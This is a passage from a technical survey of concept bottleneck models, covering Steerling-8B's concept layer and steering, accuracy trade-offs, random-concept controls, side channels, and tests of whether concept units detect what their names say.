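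The score counts an edit as a success whatever else it changes, even if someone who wanted the same person smiling gets a different smiling person. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of an edit that adds a smile but also changes the person's hair colour. They say that an automated measure can't easily detect this, and that an unbiased human study would be difficult and expensive. The third training objective penalises changes to the other named concepts, but hair colour isn't one of the eight.

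Existing data allows a partial check. CelebA, the face dataset used in most of these experiments, has labels for 40 attributes. Researchers could use a classifier to count how many of the others change when someone edits "smiling". This would catch changes to the hair but miss any that the 40 attributes don't cover.

Another gap in the diffusion version is that the concept layer is switched off for the noisiest 60% of the range, because the picture in these early steps is too noisy for the encoder to recognise concepts. By the time the layer starts working, the earlier steps have probably settled much of the picture's layout. Kulkarni and colleagues report no measure of how much of a picture the named concepts determine.

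### Why text needs unnamed units

A language model writes by repeatedly scoring every *token* (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary and choosing one with a high score. Suppose the text so far is "The goldfinch has a black". The concept "birds" favours "cap", "wing" and "bill" over "keyboard", but it doesn't help choose among the three. It also doesn't determine that a noun should come next, or that the sentence is in English. More concepts would narrow the choice further, but no finite list covers everything a person might write about and every way of phrasing it.

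*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) gives the same reason for adding an unnamed part to a language model that writes protein sequences. A generator's output space is far larger than a classifier's, and too large for known concepts alone to model.

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Sun and colleagues use concept layers to classify and generate text. Their classifier is a cheaper alternative to Ludan and colleagues' text bottleneck, which relies on GPT-4. Sun and colleagues label the concepts automatically without querying a large language model, and the trained classifier doesn't query one for new documents either. This lets them train on datasets with more than 500,000 examples.

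The named concepts in a generative model can be very broad. Madsen and colleagues report that Sun and colleagues' concepts for a dataset of news stories were categories such as world, sport, business and technology. Four units like these can set a story's subject but can't determine its full text, so the model also uses unnamed units.

If the unnamed units also encode the subject, turning "sport" down and "business" up may have little effect, because information about sport still reaches the output through those units. Sun and colleagues therefore train the unnamed units to contain as little concept information as possible. A standard way to do this is adversarial training, in which a small classifier learns to predict the subject from the unnamed units while the language model learns to make those predictions fail. Even if the language model succeeds, a more powerful classifier might still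 detect the subject.

Even if each concept unit encoded only its named concept, other information could still influence the output. A language model takes the words it has already written as input, so a story that has mentioned a goalkeeper and a penalty will tend to stay on football regardless of the concept units' values.

### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, has trained a general-purpose language model with a concept layer built in from the start. It released the weights of the model, Steerling-8B, in February 2026 (Guide Labs, *Steerling-8B*, 2026). Steerling-8B has eight billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. As a diffusion language model, it fills in masked tokens, in blocks of 64, instead of writing strictly from left to right. All the results below are the company's own, and no independent test of them appears to exist yet.

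A general-purpose model needs a much longer concept list than a model for news stories. Madsen and colleagues built theirs by having a language model tag 44 million short passages from web pages, papers, code and other sources. They grouped the tags into about 33,000 concepts and trained a smaller model to label the rest of the training text, about 11 billion passages in all. In a blind test, people rated how well each concept's name fitted a set of words typical of it. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

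A label indicates that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not at which word. Steerling's training therefore combines the concept's probabilities at each token, using the same formula that Fang and colleagues applied to regions of a photograph.

The concept layer sits just before the output. At each position, the network has computed a vector h, which it would normally use directly to score the possible tokens. The layer splits h into three parts:

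h = k + u + ε.

Here k is the sum of the named concepts' vectors, each multiplied by the concept's estimated probability, and u is the same kind of sum for about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself. The *residual* ε is whatever is left over. Each token y has its own vector W_y, and its score is the dot product h · W_y, so the score splits in the same way:

score(y) = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y.

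The first term splits into one contribution per concept. After a later stage of training, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at each position, so a person could in principle read the whole list of active concepts.

This decomposition is exact, as Madsen and colleagues stress, but only because ε is defined as h − k − u. Replacing all the concept vectors with random ones would change ε, but the sum would still be exact. For the same reason, the layer passes everything in h on to the output. Guide Labs' claim in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* that the layer "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts" is therefore too strong.

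Madsen and colleagues limit the residual through training. They randomly drop out part of ε, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so that the model learns not to depend on it. They also train u to reconstruct whatever the true named concepts leave out, and penalise correlation between k and u.

### How much the named concepts contribute

Madsen and colleagues measure how far the model relies on its concepts by taking the absolute size of each of the three terms in a token's score. *Concept contribution* is the share that comes from named and unnamed concepts, with the residual making up the rest. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the score for "cap" consists of 2.0 from named concepts, 6.5 from unnamed ones and −1.5 from the residual. The score is 7.0, and the concept contribution is (2.0 + 6.5) / (2.0 + 6.5 + 1.5) = 85%.

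The real figure was 85.1% after the main training run, 87.6% after a further stage called mid-training, and 89.3% after the model learned to follow instructions. But the measure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so a concept contribution of 85% could include a named share anywhere from 0 to 85%. In the example, named concepts supply only 20% of the total. Reporting the first term separately would fix this.

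Some of the unnamed concepts are recognisable. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists units for British spelling, typographic errors, broken Unicode characters, numbers spelled out as words, and "you" in six languages. A list of subjects and tones would probably leave most of these out, which helps explain why a text model needs unnamed concepts. But researchers named these units after training, as with Discover-then-Name, so the names still need testing.

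The named and unnamed parts also became less separate at the end of training. Madsen and colleagues' measure of the overlap between them fell from 1.91 to 1.55 during mid-training, then rose to 2.86 when the model learned to follow instructions. The measure covers only linear correlation, so the two parts could share more information than it detects.

The evidence about the residual is mixed. The release post reports that removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But in an earlier experiment with models of about a billion parameters, Madsen and colleagues trained one without a residual, and it did clearly worse. Its score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a residual. They therefore kept the residual.

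These findings don't necessarily conflict. A model may need the residual while its concepts are still forming and rely on it less later, especially if training keeps dropping parts of it. The benchmarks in the release post may also be poor at detecting what the residual does, since a model can pick the right answer from a short list without the information it would need to write a fluent paragraph.

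### Steering Steerling

Madsen and colleagues steer the model towards a concept by adding the concept's vector, scaled by a chosen strength, to the network's internal vectors at each masked position. They tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. The model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and a language model gave the text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly the concept appeared and one for the quality of the text. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either is low.

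| Method | Concept | Text quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The first three rows are for the model before mid-training. Steering made the concept more prominent than a prompt did, but it produced worse text, and about a third of the concepts did not become active at any strength. Madsen and colleagues concluded that the model hadn't learned to use such additions because its training had never included them. So they included four short steering phases in mid-training, which rewarded the model for activating the added concept and for giving more probability to words typical of it. This helped, but the overall score only matched that of the earlier model given an ordinary prompt.

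A strong steering effect on the text also doesn't show that the effect came through the named concept. Steering adds a signal in earlier layers of the network, so it can change the unnamed concepts and the residual as well.

Suppressing a concept is a more direct edit, but the exact decomposition caused an unexpected problem. A concept's vector raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the contribution of "academic and commercial publishing", words such as "publisher" became less likely, as intended, but unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely because the concept had been lowering their scores. They now subtract only the positive contributions, which works better but doesn't fully remove the concept from the sum.

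Steerling-8B is a usable but not strong language model. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for LLaMA 2 7B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B, which both used more computation in training.

A discussion forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises a more basic concern, that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The post offers no test of this, and the arithmetic partly answers the concern, since every active named concept adds something to the token scores. But the addition could be too small to change which token is chosen, or the unnamed concepts could already favour the same token. The weights are public, so outsiders could check by applying Debot and Marra's replacement test to k while leaving u and ε unchanged.

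## What the readable step costs in accuracy

Classifiers can often do without the unnamed numbers that generators need, but relying on named concepts alone may make them less accurate.

### When a loss is unavoidable

Let X be the input, C the true concept values and Y the output. The information that the concepts leave out is

I(Y; X | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | X, C),

where H is uncertainty in bits. If this is zero, the concept list is complete, and a good enough label predictor loses nothing by receiving only the concepts. If it is above zero, a strict bottleneck that passes on only the true concept values loses information, and no amount of training can recover it.

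Suppose goldfinches and warblers are equally common and can always be told apart in a photograph. If the only concept is "yellow breast", which both birds have, the missing information is 1 bit and no label predictor can be right more than half the time. Adding a second concept, "black cap", that applies to 90% of goldfinches and 10% of warblers reduces the missing information to 0.47 bits and raises the best possible accuracy to 90%. A soft bottleneck can exceed that limit only through leakage.

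Information missing from the concepts doesn't always lower accuracy. If the concepts make a goldfinch 80% likely, and the photograph would change that to 70% or 90%, the model's answer is "goldfinch" either way, and only its confidence estimate is worse.

A complete list doesn't prevent a loss either, because the model still has to predict the concepts. CUB's voted labels are complete, yet the joint model that Koh and colleagues trained on them was less accurate than the standard one. They checked whether the loss came from passing information through a layer of only 112 numbers. A standard network with such a layer misidentified 17.5% of birds, and one without it 17.3%, a difference within the variation between training runs. So the narrow layer by itself has little effect on accuracy, and the loss comes from making each number match a concept.

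### When a bottleneck needs less data

With limited data, a bottleneck can be more accurate than a direct model. Koh and colleagues analyse a linear case with d input numbers and k concepts. Each concept is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and the output is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise. Let σ_Y² be the variance of the output's own noise and σ_C² the variance that noise in the concepts adds to the output. A trained model's *excess error* is the amount by which its squared error exceeds the lowest achievable. The bottleneck's excess error, divided by that of a direct regression from input to output, is at most about

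((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

A rough count of weights explains this bound. Fitting p weights to n examples adds an error of about p times the noise variance, divided by n. The direct regression fits d weights against both kinds of noise, which adds d(σ_Y² + σ_C²)/n. In the bottleneck, the label predictor fits only k weights against the output noise, which adds kσ_Y²/n, and the concept predictor adds dσ_C²/n. Dividing the bottleneck's total by the direct regression's total gives the bound.

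With a tenth as many concepts as inputs, σ_Y² = 4, and σ_C² = 1, the bound is (0.1 × 4 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.28, so the bottleneck has at most 28% of the direct model's excess error. If most of the noise is in the concepts instead, with σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 4, the bound is 0.82 and the bottleneck helps much less.

Total error falls by less than these ratios suggest. With 100 inputs, 10 concepts and 1,000 examples, the excess error is 0.5 for the direct model and 0.14 for the bottleneck. Noise adds 5 to each, so the totals are 5.5 and 5.14, a reduction of under 7%. The bottleneck's advantage also shrinks as the number of examples grows, while any error from missing concepts remains. If an incomplete list of concepts adds 0.1 to the bottleneck's error, the bottleneck is more accurate only with fewer than about 3,600 examples.

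### Gaps between models with the same backbone

To measure how much accuracy a bottleneck loses, researchers have to compare it with an ordinary classifier on the same backbone, because the backbone also affects accuracy. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing ResNet-50 with the newer Perception Encoder raised a plain linear classifier's accuracy on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, from 91.30% to 96.56%. A bottleneck on a newer backbone can therefore be more accurate than an older black box but less accurate than an ordinary classifier on its own backbone.

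De Santis and colleagues compared several bottlenecks using the same backbone on each dataset, ResNet-18 for CUB and ResNet-50 for the other two. In the table, the first row for each dataset shows results with a limit of about five concepts per decision, and the second shows the average over six limits from 5 to 30. The VLG-CBM results are for the corrected version, which needed too much computation to run on ImageNet.

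| Dataset | Concepts per decision | Original network | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | M-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 5 | 76.67% | 58.08% | 69.12% | 73.70% |
| CUB | 5 to 30 | 76.67% | 71.09% | 72.25% | 74.18% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.15% | 62.20% | – | 72.18% |
| ImageNet | 5 to 30 | 76.15% | 69.08% | – | 73.64% |
| Skin lesions | 5 | 79.37% | 61.44% | 64.55% | 72.75% |
| Skin lesions | 5 to 30 | 79.37% | 67.55% | 72.61% | 75.51% |

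With five concepts per decision, the label-free CBM lost 14 to 19 points of accuracy and M-CBM lost 3 to 7. M-CBM is the team's own method, and it has a built-in advantage in this comparison because its concepts come from the backbone's features. Its accuracy also depends on which model labels the concepts. When the team replaced GPT-4.1 with the openly available InternVL3.5, accuracy with five concepts fell from 73.70% to 71.40% on CUB and from 72.18% to 56.76% on ImageNet, where its gap to the backbone grew from 4 points to 19.

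Tapli and colleagues report much smaller gaps on ImageNet100 between bottlenecks and a linear classifier trained on the same backbone's features. They trained bottlenecks on four backbones, using concept values from several vision-language models, including SigLIP and SAIL.

| Backbone | Linear classifier | Bottleneck, SigLIP concepts | Bottleneck, SAIL concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.30% | 90.12% | 85.56% |
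| DINOv2 | 92.72% | 91.74% | 89.28% |
| Franca | 94.10% | 93.68% | 88.40% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.56% | 96.14% | 93.56% |

With SigLIP, two of the bottlenecks came within half a percentage point of the linear classifier. But on Places365, which has photographs of 365 kinds of scene, a bottleneck with ResNet-50 and SAIL scored 35.44%, against 47.33% for the linear classifier.

The ImageNet100 bottlenecks also had 4,751 concepts, more than twice the 2,048 features that ResNet-50 produces. A bottleneck with that many concepts can be accurate regardless of what the concepts mean.

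### Accuracy from meaningless concepts

Suppose a network describes each image with two features, a₁ and a₂, and scores "goldfinch" as 2a₁ + a₂. Someone inserts two "concepts" with weights picked at random:

c₁ = a₁ + 2a₂ and c₂ = 3a₁ − a₂.

Solving these equations for the features gives a₁ = (c₁ + 2c₂)/7 and a₂ = (3c₁ − c₂)/7, so the original score is (5c₁ + 3c₂)/7. A linear label predictor with weights of 5/7 and 3/7 therefore gives exactly the same answers as the original network, whether the concepts are named "yellow breast" and "black cap" or anything else.

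*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to networks with many features. If a network's d features always lie in a flat subspace with only m dimensions, m random concepts are almost certainly enough to recover them all. Real features probably lie near a curved surface, in which case the number of random concepts needed still grows mainly with the surface's dimension and only logarithmically with d. The paper proves exact recovery only for the flat case, and a curved surface may need a more flexible label predictor than the usual linear one.

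Experiments with several kinds of meaningless concept agree with this reasoning.

- **Random words.** Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, replaced concepts with random words and got similar accuracy. According to De Santis and colleagues, this happens once there are roughly half as many concepts as features and the label predictor can use all of them.
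- **An untrained concept layer.** When Srivastava, Yan and Weng introduced VLG-CBM in 2024, they also showed that a label predictor on top of a random concept layer matches the black box as the number of concepts approaches the number of features. The effect weakens when the label predictor may use only a few concepts per class.
- **Random strings and Roman law.** Tapli and colleagues built linear bottlenecks for ImageNet100 from strings such as "psybxtfoxqxlw" and from terms in a Wikipedia article on Roman law. Both kinds scored above 85%.
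- **Random projections.** Schmalwasser and colleagues drew the concept weights from a normal distribution, froze them and trained only the label predictor. As they added concepts, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck on all four of their datasets, including CUB. Published bottlenecks with the same number of concepts were only marginally better.

Given these controls, a small accuracy gap is no evidence that the concepts work. Real concepts may still be meaningful. For example, a detector for "black cap" may work well in a model that would have been just as accurate without it.

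Schmalwasser and colleagues also measured how much a trained label predictor can hide. They used synthetic pictures of shapes that vary in colour and texture, for which the true concepts and the correct rule from concepts to class are known. They compared the trained label predictor with the correct rule, applying both to the same predicted concepts. With 36 classes, guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

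| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, trained label predictor | Task accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP scores (label-free CBM) | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| GroundingDINO detections (VLG-CBM) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The four models look equally good on task accuracy because the trained label predictor had learned to turn the faulty concept values into right answers. The detector in the last row rarely found a concept that was present, but it could still be right 85% of the time because most concepts are absent from any one picture. The team attributes the detector's failure to its training on natural images, which look nothing like shapes on a white background, so the result is an extreme case.

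### Counting the concepts behind a decision

Recovering the features from random concepts usually requires many of them at once, as the equations for a₁ and a₂ each required both. One defence is therefore to limit how many concepts the label predictor may use. Srivastava, Yan and Weng proposed the *number of effective concepts* (NEC), the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for each class. If W is the label predictor's table of weights, with one entry for each concept k and class r, then

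NEC = (number of non-zero entries of W) / (number of classes).

In the example with two birds and three concepts, all six weights are non-zero, so the NEC is 3. Setting one weight to zero would lower the NEC to 2.5. To compare models at a chosen NEC, researchers raise the penalty on each model's weights until enough of them become zero.

De Santis and colleagues point out that NEC is unfair to tasks with few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model. That may be too few if the appearance of a class varies a lot. For example, recognising pineapples both when peeled and when growing in a field may take many concepts, even though each photograph needs only a few.

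Their alternative, the *number of contributing concepts* (NCC), counts concepts separately for each decision. A concept's contribution to a class is the absolute size of its value times its weight. For one image and one class, the count is the smallest number of concepts whose contributions add up to at least a share τ of the total (the team uses τ = 0.95). NCC averages these counts over all images and classes.

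In the worked example, the contributions to "goldfinch" were 1.5 from the bill, 0.9 from the breast and 0.2 from the cap. The first two make up 92% of the total, so all three are needed to reach 95%. The contributions to "warbler" were 3.6, 0.6 and 0.2, and the first two make up just over 95%. The count for this photograph is therefore 3 for goldfinch and 2 for warbler, an average of 2.5. The real calculation uses standardised logits in place of these probabilities. If τ is 1, every concept with a non-zero weight counts unless its value is exactly zero, so NCC equals NEC.

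The next table gives M-CBM's accuracy when each measure is fixed at 5.

| Dataset | Classes | Original network | NEC of 5 | NCC of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 200 | 76.67% | 72.54% | 73.70% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 76.15% | 71.23% | 72.18% |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 79.37% | 69.38% | 72.75% |

As expected, the choice of measure matters most for skin lesions, which have the fewest classes. The skin model could use 29 concepts in all at an NEC of 5, compared with 47 at an NCC of 5. But this extra freedom makes a model harder to interpret. On CUB, a model with an NCC of 5 gives non-zero weights to 271 of its 278 concepts, and the contributions left out of the count can determine which of two species with nearly equal scores the model predicts.

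Limiting the number of concepts weakens the random-word effect without removing it. On CUB, De Santis and colleagues replaced M-CBM's concepts with phrases such as "bird pizza" and had GPT-4.1 label the images for them as usual. The real concepts did better at an NCC of 3 to 5, but from about 10 upwards the two were similar. Random words would therefore score about as well in most of the settings behind the "5 to 30" row for CUB. Even at low NCCs, models built on random words scored far above chance.

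A low NCC also doesn't prevent leakage if the concept labels already contain the answer, as they do in the original VLG-CBM. With random words as concepts, that model still came close to the black box's accuracy at an NCC of 1.5.

### Side channels in classifiers

Other researchers accept that the concepts are incomplete and add an explicit side channel that carries extra information to the final prediction. Debot and Marra show that many such designs are versions of the same model, y = f(c, z), where y is the prediction, c is the concepts and z is the side channel. The designs differ in what z contains.

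| Design | What the side channel carries | How the label predictor uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept residual model | A vector of unnamed numbers | A neural network receives it along with the concepts |
| Concept embedding model | Two vectors for each concept | A neural network receives a mixture of them |
| Hybrid post-hoc CBM | An extra score | It adds this to the score from the concepts |
| Concept memory reasoner | The choice of one rule from a learned list | It applies that rule to the concepts |

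In the last design, a neural network uses the photograph to choose a rule, and the rule then makes the prediction using only concepts. The rule can be as readable as "black cap and cone-shaped bill means goldfinch", but the network's choice of rule is unexplained. The network could identify the goldfinch first and then choose a rule that the bird satisfies, so the design is not a strict bottleneck, though it can look like one.

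Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, hide their side channel inside the concepts. For each concept i, the network computes a score cᵢ between 0 and 1 and two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". It passes on the mixture

zᵢ = cᵢ zᵢ,present + (1 − cᵢ) zᵢ,absent.

Suppose a photograph has a "black cap" score of 0.8, a present vector of (2, 0) and an absent vector of (0, 1). The label predictor receives their weighted average, (1.6, 0.2). If a second photograph had the same score and absent vector but a present vector of (1, 3), the label predictor would receive (0.8, 2.6). A reader would see "black cap: 0.8" both times. The model computes the present and absent vectors from the photograph, so they can encode the species, the background or anything else that helps predict the label. This extra capacity lets such models match the accuracy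 of black-box models even with a poor concept list, but the scores alone don't explain the output.

Debot and Marra measure reliance on z by replacing it with a draw from its average distribution over the training data. The share of predictions that stay the same is the *sidechannel independence score*. With 1,000 test images, the measured score is within about 4 percentage points of the true score with 95% confidence. The score could be low partly because the label predictor performs poorly on an average z, which it never received in training. Even when the score is high, the concept values themselves, which the method treats as readable, could contain hidden information.

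Several designs were tested on CelebA, where the concepts are incomplete, and on a task of adding two handwritten digits, where they are complete. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel in both tasks, even though the digits alone would have been enough for the addition. Ordinary training does not discourage a model from using a side channel when one is available.

Debot and Marra propose a training penalty that grows with the difference between the predictions made with the real z and with its replacement. With this penalty, models with a neural label predictor reached high accuracy on the addition task with almost no use of the side channel. Models with a linear predictor could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both, because a weighted sum of the concepts can't do the task. On CelebA, they trained a linear model to predict whether a face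 is young. Without the penalty, many of its largest weights were on unnamed numbers. Adding the penalty moved the large weights to concepts such as "gray hair" and lowered accuracy from 84.94% to 84.75%.

### Is the trade-off real?

Debot and Marra consider an accuracy gap inevitable in practice, because people can rarely write a concept list that captures everything relevant in a photograph. The results of De Santis and colleagues suggest that keeping explanations short also lowers accuracy. For every method and dataset they tested, accuracy was higher when they averaged over longer explanations than when they allowed only five concepts.

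Koh and colleagues, however, found no loss of accuracy on knee x-rays, where radiologists assign the grade using the same concepts as the model. Design changes can also greatly shrink the gap, as the penalty on side channels did for CelebA. A measured gap may therefore be due more to a weak labelling model or a badly chosen list of concepts than to readable steps in general.

Tapli and colleagues develop this second view furthest. They argue that many recent bottlenecks have a *linearity problem*. If the concept predictor multiplies the features f(x) by a matrix W_c, and the label predictor multiplies the result by W_f, the output is W_f W_c f(x). Since W_f W_c is itself a single matrix, the whole model is equivalent to a linear classifier on the features. They are right that such a model's accuracy can be unrelated to what its concepts mean, but their conclusion that it bypasses the concepts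 goes slightly too far, since editing a concept value still changes the output.

CBM-Suite has three remedies. The first checks the concept list before training. A vision-language model scores every concept on an image. The method then converts the 100 highest scores into shares p that add up to 1 and computes their entropy, −Σ p log p. Low entropy means a few concepts stand out. With SAIL on ImageNet100, the entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law concepts and 4.57 for random strings. These values are equivalent to spreading the shares evenly over about 39, 90 and 96 concepts.

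The check is much less reliable with other vision-language models. With CLIP on CUB, the Roman law terms had a lower entropy (4.42) than the dataset's own bird attributes (4.46), so the check would have selected the law terms. Tapli and colleagues also used the check to clean up a list in which a quarter of the entries were random words. Most of the concepts it removed were real attributes, and only 17.9% were random words.

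The second remedy puts a non-linear step inside the concept predictor, so that the two matrices no longer merge into one. Tapli and colleagues then repeated the random-string test on ImageNet100, using SAIL and ResNet-50. The linear bottleneck's accuracy hardly changed, while the non-linear one's fell by about 25 points, so meaning now affects accuracy. But even with random strings, the non-linear bottleneck's accuracy was still around 60%, compared with 1% for guessing.

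The third remedy is *distillation*, which trains the label predictor both to give the right answers and to imitate the scores of a linear classifier trained directly on the features. The next table shows the effects of the last two remedies separately.

| Bottleneck on ImageNet100 (SAIL, ResNet-50) | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.96% | 90.37% |
| Non-linear | 82.27% | 85.56% |

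The linear classifier scored 91.30%. The linear bottleneck came within a point of that, but its accuracy barely depends on its concepts. Making the concepts matter lowered accuracy by nearly 6 points, and distillation recovered about 3 of them. These results suggest that better design reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. Distillation may also make the label predictor more likely to use hidden information in the concept values, and Tapli and colleagues say distilled models need further checks for this.

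The best evidence against a lasting trade-off is SigLIP's accuracy gap of less than half a point with the same non-linear design. But the random-string test was run only with SAIL, the model whose scores separate relevant concepts from irrelevant ones most clearly and whose bottlenecks lose the most accuracy. With SigLIP, the entropies for relevant concepts and random strings on ImageNet100 were almost the same, at 4.49 and 4.52. The gap may be small because SigLIP supplies better concept values, or because its values carry more information about the image whatever the concepts are called. If a SigLIP bottleneck built on random strings also scored above 90%, the small gap would not show how much accuracy is lost by using real concepts.

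## Whether a concept means what its name says

A model can give the right final answer using concepts that mean nothing, so task accuracy can't show whether a unit called "yellow breast" responds to yellow breasts. Concept accuracy is a more direct measure, but it can also be high when the unit responds to something else.

A unit can predict a concept accurately without detecting it. One reason is that many concepts are rare. If only 10% of birds have a black cap, a unit that always gives "no" is right 90% of the time. Another reason is that concepts occur together, so a unit that detects cone-shaped bills can also be accurate on black caps.

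Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, give a bound on how well such substitutes can do. Suppose a model already predicts some concepts perfectly, and s of their values are clues to one more concept. Each clue occurs in at least a share β of the photographs, and when it occurs, it gives the wrong answer at most a share α of the time. Then a predictor that uses only the clues can have an error of at most

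α + (1 − β)^s.

The second term is the chance that a photograph contains none of the clues. With ten clues that each occur in 30% of photographs and mislead 2% of the time, the bound is 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.05, so "black cap" could be about 95% accurate in a model that never uses the top of the head. The formula assumes that the clues occur independently. If they always occurred together, 70% of photographs would have none.

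CUB's voted labels are an extreme case, because the species determines every one of them.

### Saliency maps of single concepts

A saliency map estimates how much each pixel affects a concept's value, which helps show what the concept unit responds to. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) used three methods to draw these maps for bird models built to Koh and colleagues' design. One method, Integrated Gradients, gradually changes random noise into the photograph and adds up each pixel's effect along the way.

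Margeloiu and colleagues chose training photographs on which the models had predicted the concept correctly. For "wing pattern", the saliency maps covered the whole bird, both in a jointly trained model and in one whose two stages were trained independently. For "leg color", none of the three saliency methods highlighted the leg. The researchers conclude that the concepts "do not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in input space".

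The maps don't support so strong a conclusion. They come from a handful of photographs, and a network may need the outline of the whole bird to work out where the wing is. The maps may also misrepresent how the network works. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are nearly identical, which shows how little such maps can reveal. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

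### Changing the rest of the picture

Raman and colleagues change the picture and record what happens to the concept's value, rather than using saliency maps. A concept's "local region" is the part of the picture that is enough to determine it, such as the tail for "tail colour". A concept predictor respects locality if changes outside that region do not change the value.

Their harshest test is an adversarial search for the pixel changes outside the region that move the concept's value the most. They ran it on simple pictures with a triangle or a square at each of several positions. The shape at each position was independent of the others, and every model they trained had perfect concept accuracy. Even so, the search moved the average concept value by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Deeper networks did worse even when the number of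 parameters stayed the same.

This shows that a model can predict concepts accurately and still be sensitive to irrelevant pixels. But the altered pictures may not look like real photographs, so the result doesn't show that irrelevant pixels matter in ordinary use.

The masking test is closer to ordinary use. It blacks out either the concept's own region or that of an unrelated concept, and measures the average change in the concept's value. The table gives the results for the shapes, CUB and everyday photographs from COCO.

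| Model | Shapes: own region | Shapes: unrelated region | Birds: own region | Birds: unrelated region | COCO: own region | COCO: unrelated region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Label-free CBM | – | – | 0.053 | 0.052 | – | – |
| Concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.384 | 0.329 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

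On the shapes, the standard CBM behaved almost as it should. Hiding a shape changed that shape's concept values by 0.5 on average, as would happen with a real shape detector that gave the same default output for every blank space.

On birds, hiding the relevant part had hardly more effect than hiding an unrelated one. The evidence is how close the two columns are. The low numbers alone prove little, because most concepts are absent from any given bird, and covering its tail should not raise a value that is already near zero. In one photograph, blacking out the tail did not change the predicted tail colour, and Raman and colleagues explain that the model infers the colour from the head and body.

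Black patches are also unlike anything in the training photographs, but patches of average colour gave similar results. CUB marks only the centre of each body part, so a patch may still leave some of a wing or tail uncovered.

Raman and colleagues see promise in concept embedding models and probabilistic CBMs, whose values changed less under the adversarial search on the shapes (0.72 and 0.64, against 1.00 for the standard CBM). But these two designs did worse in the masking test on the same pictures, where hiding an unrelated shape changed their values by about a third, compared with 0.05 in the standard CBM.

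Their remaining test compares pictures that agree on one concept but differ in others, and records the largest gap in the predicted value of the shared concept. The gap shrank as the training data covered more combinations of concepts. With half of the available combinations, it was 0.06 for shapes and 0.14 for birds and COCO. This fits the bound above, since varied combinations make each concept a worse clue to the others. Part of the improvement may come from having more pictures, because leaving out combinations also leaves out the pictures that show them.

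### Birds with one feature replaced

The most direct way to check "yellow breast" would be to test the model on a bird that has every feature of its species except the usual breast color. Few such birds exist, so Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated images of them in *SUB*. Their test set has 38,400 realistic images covering 768 combinations of a CUB species and a substituted attribute, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

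An image generator prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. The researchers therefore had it draw the jay alongside a second bird, on which a yellow crown is easy to draw, starting both from the same random noise. At each step, they averaged the two drawings wherever they were similar, and they loosened this link as the images took shape. They then discarded the second bird. A vision-language model selected the best tenth of the images, and people checked a sample for each attribute and dropped attributes that failed in more than 10% of cases.

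For the altered jay, a CBM predicted exactly the concept list of a normal blue jay, including "blue crown". Bader and colleagues report that neither concept bottlenecks nor leading vision-language models could reliably detect the substituted attributes. Bottlenecks had this problem whether they were trained on per-image or species-wide labels, so CUB's voted labels can't be the only cause.

Generated images may be harder to read than photographs, but the researchers used only species that a separate classifier had identified every time in unaltered generated images, so the generator's style didn't hide the species. The models had enough information to recognise the jay but still got its crown wrong.

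### How well CLIP's scores match human labels

When CLIP supplies the concept values, they have not been trained on human labels. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP's scores with human labels on three datasets with expert-defined concepts. AwA2 contains photographs of animals, and RIVAL has only 18 concepts, which are easier than CUB's. The last two columns show the effect of a remedy described below.

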